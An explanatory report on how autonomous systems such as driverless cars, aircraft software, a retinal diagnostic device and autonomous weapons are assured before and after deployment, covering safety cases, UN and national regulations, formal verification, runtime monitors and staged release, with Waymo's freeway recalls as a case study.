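A search for defeaters, or doubts about the case, can only find those that somebody thinks of. A team that records twenty answered defeaters may have reviewed the case thoroughly, or may have chosen easy ones. Reviewers from outside the project who have access to the raw results are more likely to raise the difficult ones.

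### How confident should anyone be?

Some researchers want to express confidence in the top claim as a probability, calculated from the confidence in each subclaim. Suppose a case depends on ten subclaims, and assessors are 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the same flaw would make all ten false together, it is 95%. If at most one can be false at a time, it is 50%. The result depends heavily on how the doubts are related, which assessors rarely know, and the 95% figures are often judgements themselves.

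*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety case can give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method is cautious, and that they apply it only after reviewers have judged the argument sound. But they accept that the resulting numbers mean little in absolute terms and are useful only for comparisons, such as finding which of two designs leaves more doubt. Adelard's templates likewise describe the calculation of confidence as a research topic, and often use a judgement that no significant doubt remains instead. A figure such as "97% confidence that the system is safe" should therefore have little influence on a deployment decision unless it comes from a statistical test whose assumptions someone has checked.

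There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Industries that adopted them often changed their rules, technology and training too, so a fall in accidents would not show which change was responsible. Much of the research concerns whether the methods are practical. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* mentions a study that interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in a case, but interviews cannot show whether that confidence is justified. Paterson and colleagues report that several teams have applied AMLAS, including to a wildfire alarm and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, and that more case studies are under way to evaluate it. These studies can show that a team can produce a clear argument. Researchers could test whether the arguments help people make better decisions by giving reviewers systems with known faults,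 providing a safety case to only half the reviewers, and comparing how many faults each group finds.

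## What evidence do regulators require before deployment?

Someone outside the development team has to accept the evidence for most high-risk systems before they go into use. The required evidence varies by field. Medical regulators often want a clinical study with numerical results, and aviation regulators specify in detail how engineers must develop and check software. The newest rules for driverless vehicles contain few fixed tests and require manufacturers to argue that their vehicles are safe.

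### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, supporters include Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The UN rules on automated driving systems come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Most members have an authority that approves each type of vehicle before sale, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and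 Canada. It has no legal force of its own, and each country decides whether to write it into national law. Both versions cover systems that perform the whole driving task within a stated operational design domain, including systems that may ask a person to take over.

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives member countries six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. Official guidance on how to interpret it will probably come later. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists March 2027 as a possible adoption date. Authorities may therefore receive the first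 applications before they have official guidance.

### What a manufacturer must show

Both versions require a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The more detailed driving requirements are also qualitative. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Sidley, the draft Global Technical Regulation requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe.

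Some basic definitions are still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) includes a session report in which the organisation Sentient Futures asked for animals to count as road users. Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. The draft does list animal behaviours that a system may encounter, in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviours.

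A manufacturer must operate a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities for managing safety from development until the vehicles leave service. Internal and external auditors check this system periodically. Their audits provide indirect evidence about the vehicles because they can show, for example, whether engineers investigate near misses and whether anyone has the authority to stop a release.

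Manufacturers present the direct evidence in a safety case for the driving system. They define the operational design domain, argue that the remaining risk within it is acceptable, and support the argument with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. They must also show that their simulators are credible and that they understand the simulators' limits.

Under Regulation No. 185, the national approval authority reviews the safety case and can run its own tests. An explanatory proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs describes how assessors might choose these tests. They look at the system's design and the claims in its safety case, then pick scenarios inside, at the edge of, or outside the operational design domain. For a car designed only for dry motorways, an assessor could simulate a sudden downpour to check that the car stops safely or hands over to its driver.

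After deployment, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles. They must promptly notify authorities of the most serious events, send fuller reports soon afterwards, and report broader trends regularly. Each vehicle must also store safety-related data so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

Deciding which events matter is difficult. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, objects that the draft counts any injury that needs "medical attention", which could include one treated with a bandage from a pharmacy. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants US regulators to collect the number of miles driven as well. Without the mileage, ten crashes in 1 million miles would look the same as ten in 100 million.

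Near misses could give an earlier warning than crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of near-miss indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from driving records, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The records come from human drivers, so manufacturers still need to check whether the same indicator gives warning of an automated system's mistakes.

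### Why the rules contain few pass/fail tests

Japan's representative told a WP.29 meeting in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

A fixed set of tests reveals little about rare failures. Suppose an authority runs 50 track scenarios once each. A car that fails 1 in 100 such scenarios has about a 60% chance of passing them all. If the manufacturer knows the scenarios in advance, it can also tune the car to pass them without making it safer elsewhere. The authority could demand a proven death rate instead, but Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

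Systems also differ too much for one list of tests. A lorry that drives itself only on motorways needs different tests from a self-driving taxi in a city centre. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American officials who license drivers and vehicles, supports the draft because it sets out what a system must achieve without prescribing its sensors or algorithms. Consumer Reports also sees an advantage for updates, because the manufacturer must keep its procedures running and its safety case valid after the car passes a test.

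The main objection is that nobody can measure whether a system meets the standard. The Alliance supports the Global Technical Regulation but points out that it neither defines the competent and careful driver nor explains how to demonstrate equivalence. The regulation also gives no threshold for sufficient validation, so a manufacturer can't know when it has done enough. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose the method and presumes that no approach is better than another. One company could compare its car with crash statistics and another could use a computer model of an attentive driver, and an authority would have no common scale for the two results.

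The Alliance and Consumer Reports both want objective criteria but disagree about who should assess whether they are met. The Alliance doubts that outside assessors have the technical capacity to judge a driving system in every situation it may encounter. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, a safety case could become "a documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides that its car is safe enough. AAMVA also wants third-party review, along with public summaries of each safety case. Past experience with safety cases supports independent review, but reviewers need time, skill and access to the raw results. The independent adviser for the Nimrod aircraft failed to check the work properly.

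Authorities could also combine the two approaches by requiring a few minimum tests as well as the wider argument. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults in December 2024, 79% supported a "vision test" for driverless cars. Such a test would be the same for every company and would catch a car that often misses pedestrians, though it would not show that failures are rare. The ETSC, a European road safety group, similarly argues that if a manufacturer claims its car obeys another country's traffic rules, the claim should be checked on that country's roads as well as in an audit.

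Governments are already working on amendments. In September 2026, Britain listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that lack a matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that lack a matching requirement. In October, Japan proposed a review of "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network handles every step from camera images to driving decisions. Such systems make it hard to work out why the car made a particular decision or to reproduce an accident.

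The Netherlands proposed that authorities regulate AI in cars through the manufacturer's procedures for data, training, checking and monitoring. Updated models would not need to be approved again, which would make updates much faster, but authorities would rely on indirect evidence for the part of the car most likely to change its behaviour.

### Driverless vehicles in the United States and Britain

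American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts after deployment by investigating defects and ordering recalls. No federal standard covers the driving ability of automated systems. Waymo's taxis therefore began carrying passengers without federal approval of their driving, although California and some other states require permits.

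NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) notes that countries in the 1998 agreement normally begin a process to adopt all or part of a new regulation, and must explain in writing if they cannot. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly" will not copy the new regulation into its law, partly because federal vehicle standards must be objective and specific. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and on verification and validation. It is taking comments until July 2027.

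Britain belongs to the 1958 agreement and plans to require a separate self-driving authorisation in addition to technical approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. The government's Statement of Safety Principles, still a draft when the Department for Transport consulted on it in 2026, will guide these decisions.

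The draft describes the careful and competent driver in more detail than the UN rules do, using five areas of driving behaviour, but it still sets no numerical threshold. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales had considered comparing vehicles with a careful driver, an average driver, or a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. Some of the people they consulted thought all three standards were too low.

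The Act also requires the principles to be designed so that roads across the country become safer than they would be without self-driving vehicles. Nobody can confirm this before deployment, so the Act requires the government to monitor vehicles in use, compare their performance with the principles and publish a report every year. If a vehicle falls short, the government can change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

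### Aircraft software

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers. They assess its software mainly by examining how engineers developed and tested it. The central standard is *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (2011), or DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA. American and European regulators both accept it.

Engineers first determine how badly a software failure could affect the aircraft. If it could cause a crash, the software belongs to Level A and must meet 71 objectives. Someone other than the author has to check the work for 30 of these. Software whose failure would have only minor effects belongs to Level D, which has 26 objectives. At Level A, engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement.

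Level A tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the engines are idling. Three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and one with each condition false in turn. With ten conditions joined in this way, engineers need 11 tests instead of the 1,024 that would cover every combination.

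DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software. Authorities accept Level A software in functions whose failure must be rarer than once in a billion flight hours, although Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible amount of testing could confirm that rate. Aviation relies instead on disciplined development, backup systems and decades of experience with similar software.

This approach offers less protection against a bad requirement. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. The software met its specification, but Boeing had underestimated the hazard and assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly.

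The checks on code are also much less useful for neural networks. The code that runs a network is mostly a short set of loops that multiply and add numbers, so a few test inputs can run every line but reveal little about the behaviour learned in training, which is stored in the weights.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a method called learning assurance, which it describes in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). Applicants set requirements for the training data and show that the data cover the operational design domain. They then verify the training process, measure how well the network handles new data, and check it again after installing it on the aircraft's computer. The guidance assumes that the network stops learning before approval.

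In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal to turn this work into formal specifications. It is the European proposal that comes closest to an approval route for aircraft systems built with machine learning. It covers AI that assists people and AI that works alongside them, but excludes the agency's most autonomous category, Level 3, in which the AI acts with little or no human oversight.

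### A device that diagnoses without a doctor

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), a system that checks people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. A clinic assistant photographs both eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to a specialist or another check in 12 months, without needing a doctor to interpret the images.

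The authorisation rested on a clinical study that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System*. They recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The developers froze the software before the study began. Clinic staff who had no experience photographing retinas took the pictures after four hours of training, so the study tested the system roughly as clinics would use it. Specialist photographers also took more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent centre graded them to determine who had the disease.

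The table shows the results for the 819 people with complete data. "Disease" means retinopathy that is more than mild.

| Recommendation from the device | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| See a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Check again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

The device detected the disease in 87.4% of the people who had it, against the researchers' target of 85%, and correctly gave a negative result to 89.5% of those who did not, against a target of 82.5%. Because only 198 people had the disease, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 92%, so the study does not firmly establish that it exceeds 85%. About 1 in 23 people whose result was to come back in a year already needed a specialist.

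Researchers could get this evidence from 900 people because the disease was common in the study, the device made only one decision per person, and experts could establish the right answer. Fatal car crashes are millions of times rarer per mile than retinopathy was per patient. The device's mistakes are also easier to correct than a car's, since a specialist will examine anyone it wrongly refers, and a later check may catch a case it missed. The study measured how well the device detects disease but did not follow patients to see whether fewer lost their sight.

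The FDA's rules for this type of device also require an analysis of software hazards, tests with users, a training programme, and a protocol that defines which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, makers of medical devices can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which lists future changes, such as retraining a network on more images, and the tests that each new version must pass. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can release those versions without another application. The plan still requires direct evidence after each update, whereas the Dutch proposal for cars would partly replace that evidence with checks on procedures.

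### Autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense assesses its own autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate", which depends on the weapon and the situation.

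U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous verification and validation, as well as realistic tests, before the military fields an autonomous weapon. These must show that the weapon works as intended against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. The directive sets no maximum failure rate.

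Any statistical argument is also weaker when the enemy can adapt, because an enemy who finds a flaw in the system will try to create the conditions that trigger it. A thousand successful trials against one kind of decoy would provide little evidence of how the system would handle a decoy that the enemy designs later.

Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden missile attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. After any change made following operational testing, testers must check that critical safety features still work and evaluate any new operating states that software changes create.

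The Defense Department's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems advises treating testing as a continuing activity and combining simulated and live tests. It also covers runtime assurance, in which a simpler component monitors the autonomous one and takes over if it exceeds safe limits. The quality of these tests depends partly on independent scrutiny within the department, but in May 2025 the defense secretary ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people.

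### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires a conformity assessment before anyone places a high-risk AI system on the market. The provider must show that the system meets requirements for risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For most uses listed as high-risk in the Act, such as recruitment and the operation of critical infrastructure, the provider does the assessment itself. Certain biometric systems and many AI medical devices need assessment by an outside body. Cars and aircraft remain under their own approval laws, and military systems fall outside the Act. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change in the original one. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission proposed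 a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 both the Parliament and the Council backed new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

### How the requirements compare

The table covers the main rules in each field. For the UN rules, it describes Regulation No. 185, which countries must apply in their own approval systems.

| System | Who judges | What the developer must show before deployment | What monitoring may establish later | What happens after a change |
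|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles, UN Regulation No. 185 | National approval authority | Audited safety management, a safety case, credible simulation, track and road tests | Crash rates and unforeseen situations | The manufacturer notifies the authority, which decides whether the approval still holds |
| Driverless vehicles, Britain (planned) | Government, after technical approval | Driving that meets the safety principles, and a company that takes responsibility | Whether roads become safer overall | The government can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
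| Driverless vehicles, US federal rules | Manufacturer; some states also require permits | Compliance with general vehicle standards, but no federal test of driving ability | Most evidence about driving safety | The manufacturer decides; the regulator can order a recall |
| Aircraft software | Aviation authority | Development and testing to the level that the hazard requires | Rare failures and mistaken assumptions | The manufacturer analyses the effects; major design changes need approval |
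| Retinal diagnosis, US | FDA | Clinical accuracy, hazard analysis and safe use by clinic staff | Rare malfunctions and performance in wider use | Significant changes need a new application unless an approved plan covers them |
| Autonomous weapons, US | Senior defence officials | Realistic tests, human judgement over force, and limits on unintended attacks | Performance against new enemy tactics | Testers repeat safety checks and evaluate new operating states |
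| High-risk AI, EU AI Act | Provider, or an outside body for some systems | Compliance with requirements for risk, data, oversight, accuracy and robustness | Continued compliance and serious incidents | A substantial modification needs a new assessment; planned changes do not |

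## How far can assurance before deployment replace testing in operation?

Every result that developers obtain before release, whether from a proof, a simulation or a trial, is conditional. It gives reason to expect good behaviour in operation only while the assumptions behind it hold there. If one of them fails, the system may still behave well, but the earlier result is no longer a reason to think so. The assumptions fall into four kinds:

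- **The specification is right.** The written requirements capture what people need, unlike those of the lawnmower that met its bumper requirement but was unsafe for hedgehogs.
- **The models and tests cover the surroundings.** ispace's simulations of its first Moon landing did not adequately represent the terrain on the route.
- **The deployed system matches the one that engineers analysed.** NASA's engineers checked a hand-made model of the Remote Agent, so their results depended on how faithfully they had translated its code.
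- **The system stays the same.** Software updates, retraining and worn brakes can all invalidate earlier results.

Evidence gathered before deployment can therefore replace evidence from operation only as far as people can check these assumptions in advance. How much they can check depends heavily on the system.

### Bugs in formally verified programs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research programs with machine-checked proofs. The programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, keep copies of data consistent across several computers, even when a computer crashes or the network is unreliable. Such programs are notoriously hard to write correctly. The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of reading the code and running tests with artificial network and disk errors.

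| Location | Bugs | Example | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a single network read returned only part of a request | Mostly the surroundings |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could accept an incorrect program | The match between the proof and the program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once | The specification |
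| Protocols | 0 | None | None |

To confirm the gap in IronFleet's specification, the researchers changed seven lines of the program to switch off its handling of duplicate requests. The altered server still passed verification, even though it could carry out the same request twice, which would be serious if the request were a bank transfer. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not cover it.

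One of the 11 bugs in the first row was a mismatch between the proof and the running program. Verdi's server ran out of stack memory when another computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The code that failed came directly from the verified program, but the proof did not cover memory use.

These results support formal proof more than the number of bugs suggests. The proofs covered the hardest part of each program, and nobody found a bug there, whereas mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. The code where the bugs occurred was typically only a few hundred lines long. The proofs therefore left Fonseca and colleagues with only a few, fairly obvious places to test, namely that code, the specifications and the tools. Their tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

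The researchers also found every bug in the study without putting the programs into service. For this kind of software, people can check many of the assumptions in advance because they can list what a network may do: deliver a message late, twice, in the wrong order or not at all. But the sample is small, and the researchers examined finished prototypes, so the study does not show how well the proofs would hold up after years of updates.

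In *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, takes a similar view of programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses. It argues that starting from a formal specification avoids an enormous number of bugs, but that the finished code is only as sound as its programmers' assumptions.

### Waymo's cars in construction zones

Waymo's freeway service illustrates that nobody can list everything a driverless car may encounter. After structured testing, simulation and driving on public roads, the company first offered driverless freeway rides only to its employees in Phoenix (Waymo, 2024), then opened them to the public in November 2025. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that the cars used the same software and sensors as on city streets, and that Waymo added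 closed-course and simulation tests for freeway conditions.

Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025), which announced the public freeway service, cites "comprehensive testing" and millions of freeway miles with employees and guests. It doesn't mention construction closures, so it doesn't show whether Waymo had tested its cars on them or how the cars had performed.

Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), reports that the company's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

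According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Failing to recognise the zone would suggest that training and tests had not covered the surroundings well enough. Wrong priorities would be closer to a fault in the specification, because someone had to decide how the car should weigh one danger against another.

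Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The filing does not describe how Waymo tested these changes.

In November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break, in which police hold back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them.

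Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November and was still working on the remedy for closed lanes. The company knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

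The millions of miles that Waymo cited are weak evidence about closures, because most freeway miles contain none. The seven cars that failed in May did so on the same day in the same area, so they amount to fewer than seven independent tests. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures would, by the usual calculation, need to see it encounter about 3,000 different closures without entering any. Few developers could find that many on real roads before release, but developers could create different closures on a track and in simulation by varying the cones, signs and lighting.

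Roadworks are an ordinary hazard, so more testing before release might have exposed the problem. Too little testing is a weaker explanation for the events after June, because by then Waymo knew which hazard to test for and had changed the software to deal with it. The update may have made such entries rarer, but only further driving revealed that it had not prevented them.

### Where should most of the evidence come from?

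Some engineers want to rely mainly on proof and careful design. They favour correct-by-construction methods, which derive a controller from its specification in steps that each preserve correctness. A proof also covers rare events that testing would take centuries to reach, and finding a fault by proof endangers nobody. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in their study, which supports this view. Tests of C compilers also support it, since they exposed thousands of bugs in ordinary compilers but showed that CompCert, a formally verified one, was substantially more reliable.

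This approach works best when people can fully define correct behavior. A compiler, for example, must produce machine instructions that do what the source code does. Nobody has an equally complete definition of how a car should pass a road crew at night. A controller derived from an incomplete specification will have the same gaps as the specification.

Others regard evidence from operation as essential, because developers can test only the assumptions they think of. One of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer. Few test plans would include that sequence. NHTSA (2026) also acknowledged a recall of 3,791 Waymo driving systems because a car could slow down and then drive into standing water. These faults came to light in a service with a very good record on injury crashes, so a low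 average crash rate does not rule out such faults.

However, testing in operation can expose people to risks they have not agreed to take, as it did the construction workers on Route 101. A developer also cannot have a long operational record before the first release, so someone has to decide whether to release the system based on other evidence.

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose a compromise. Instead of giving a system one approval, a regulator would approve pairs of uses and contexts, such as "deliver parcels" in "suburbs", and keep revising the list as evidence arrives. Testing has three stages, and a developer can return to an earlier one when something unexpected happens:

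- **Early-phase testing** takes place in a laboratory or on a computer model. Engineers check that the parts work together and state where the system should succeed.
- **Transitional testing** puts the system in realistic conditions under close control. Engineers deliberately look for hard cases to learn where it fails.
- **Confirmatory testing** uses the system at its real task, within the approved contexts and with close monitoring, which the developer relaxes as evidence builds up. Untrained users may reveal that their idea of success differs from the designers'.

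Their example is a delivery drone that must land at once if it loses its wireless connection, and might land on a delivery robot below. Engineers can leave the probability of losing the connection as an unknown, *p*, and calculate what it would have to be. Suppose a robot is underneath in 1% of forced landings, and the regulator allows one collision in 50,000 flights:

0.01 × *p* ≤ 1/50,000, so *p* ≤ 1/500

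The drone meets the limit in a suburb where it loses its connection once in 1,000 flights. It exceeds the limit tenfold in a city centre where buildings block the signal once in 50 flights, so the regulator would either refuse to approve it there or require it to land on roofs, away from the robots.

The calculation also makes the evidence easier to collect. Confirming the collision rate directly would take about 150,000 flights without a collision, but confirming that *p* is below 1 in 500 takes only about 1,500 flights without a lost connection. This reduction depends on the 1% figure, which engineers would have to measure separately and keep measuring as more robots come into use.

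Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their proposal with the way the FDA approves drugs for limited uses before wider ones, though they accept that the FDA's procedures would not transfer directly. Staged approval is harder for autonomous systems because developers change the software between stages, whereas a drug stays chemically the same throughout its trials. Also, unlike patients in a drug trial, pedestrians near a test vehicle usually have not consented to take part.

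California already regulates driverless vehicles in a similar way. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* describes rules that require a structured safety case and, for light vehicles, 50,000 test miles at each phase. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the crash rate is below about one per 17,000 miles, and that limit is about 30 times the human rate for reported crashes. The mileage requirement can therefore expose a poor system, but meeting it doesn't establish that a system is safe.

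The state's power to revise a permit adds protection. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes broader data reporting and enforcement tools. In November, the DMV withdrew Waymo's permission to operate on freeways but let its city service continue. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

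Staged approval is the most convincing of these approaches for systems in open surroundings, provided that proof and testing come first and each stage limits the harm a failure can cause. For a program whose task and surroundings people can describe completely, proof and testing before release can provide nearly all the assurance needed.

### Monitors that check the assumptions

Engineers can build some of the checking into the system. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) use the same model of the surroundings for a proof before deployment and for a monitor that runs once the system is deployed.

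One example is a cruise control program that receives four true-or-false inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. These can combine in 16 ways. A model checker that tries every combination at each of ten steps must check about 1.1 trillion sequences. If engineers assume that a driver never presses both pedals at once, 12 combinations remain, and the number of sequences falls to about 62 billion.

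Assuming that a driver never presses both pedals at once makes the program easier to check, but the model checker will then miss a fault that crashes the program when a driver does press both.

Ferrando and colleagues close the gap with a trace expression, a compact description of the sequences of events that the engineers consider possible. Software turns this expression into both the model for the proof and a runtime monitor. The monitor checks each event as it happens and reports an error if the expression does not allow it.

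If tests show that an assumption in the proof is wrong, engineers can correct it and repeat the proof. If the error appears after deployment, the system can hand control to a person or a backup. Each run then either stays within the conditions of the proof or triggers a warning.

The warning comes after the assumption has failed, which may be too late if the program has already crashed. The monitor also observes only the facts that reach the program, not the road itself. If a faulty sensor reports that it is safe to accelerate, and that report fits the model, the monitor accepts it.

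Monitors can also keep a safety case up to date. Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, in *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, describe a dynamic assurance case for a fleet of NASA rovers that map their surroundings together. The case relies on two checks that intercept badly wrong position readings before they affect a rover's navigation. The engineers initially estimated that each check would catch 99% of the errors it was meant to stop. Monitors on the rovers send data to the ground, such as the number of position errors, and operators can use it to see whether the estimate still looks right.

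A small change in such an estimate can have a large effect. If a check catches 95% of errors instead of 99%, five times as many get through. Operators cannot tell from a count of detected errors how many the check missed. To measure that, they would need another source of information, such as camera images of landmarks in known positions.

### A simple controller in reserve

A Simplex architecture pairs an advanced controller, which may be a large neural network, with a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. The advanced controller normally operates the system. A switch checks a safety condition at regular intervals and passes control to the backup if the condition fails.

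The earlier example of a robot approaching a wall shows how this works. The switch leaves the neural network in control only while the robot could accelerate until the next check and still stop before the wall. Otherwise, the simple controller brakes. Engineers need to prove only that the robot will still have room to stop at the end of each interval, whatever the network does during it, and that the simple controller will stop the robot within that room. Neither proof depends on the network's internals, so the network can be any size and developers can retrain it without redoing the proofs.

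All four kinds of assumption still apply, but to a much smaller part of the system. With the figures used earlier, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs about 41 centimetres of clear space. If the floor is wet and the brakes slow the robot at only half the expected rate, the network could accelerate the robot for one more interval, leaving it 30 centimetres when it needs 60 to stop. The robot would hit the wall at about 0.8 metres per second even though the proof contains no mistake.

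The backup also needs a safe action to take. A slow indoor robot can usually stop, but a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new danger, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. When stopping is unsafe or impossible, engineers have to verify a more complicated backup, such as one that steers a car to the shoulder.

Perception also limits the method. A switch could in principle stop Waymo's cars from driving through construction zones, but it would have to recognise the zones, which is one of the things the main software failed to do. A separate source of information, such as the road authority's list of planned closures, would help more than a second program that interprets the same camera images, although the list would not help with unreported closures.

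### Shadow running and limited release

Developers can gather some evidence from real surroundings before a system controls anything. In shadow running, the new software receives live sensor data and makes decisions, but a person or an older version drives. Engineers then examine the cases where the two disagree. If a human driver leaves a lane because of cones and the new software would have stayed in it, engineers can find the fault without endangering a road crew.

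Shadow running tests perception well but interaction badly because, as with a replayed recording, the new software's decisions do not change what happens next. After its first disagreement with the actual driver, the software is also responding to a situation that the driver created and that it might never have got into itself.

A limited release tests the whole interaction while exposing fewer people to any fault. Suppose an update to a fleet of 3,000 cars contains a fault that causes one dangerous event per 1,000 car-days. Releasing the update to every car at once would cause about three dangerous events a day. The table shows what a ten-day trial would achieve with different numbers of cars.

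| Cars in the trial | Car-days | Expected events | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300 | 3,000 | 3 | 95% |

A small trial exposes common faults with little harm but will probably miss a rare one. A trial large enough to expose the rare fault reliably can be expected to cause about three harmful events. Limited release therefore works best alongside monitoring that detects near misses and other harmless signs of trouble, and developers need a quick way to restore the old software.

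### Checking again after an update

Waymo's experience with school buses shows how a software update can undermine earlier evidence. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with NHTSA in 2025, its software already included a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software determined that they were in the bus's way.

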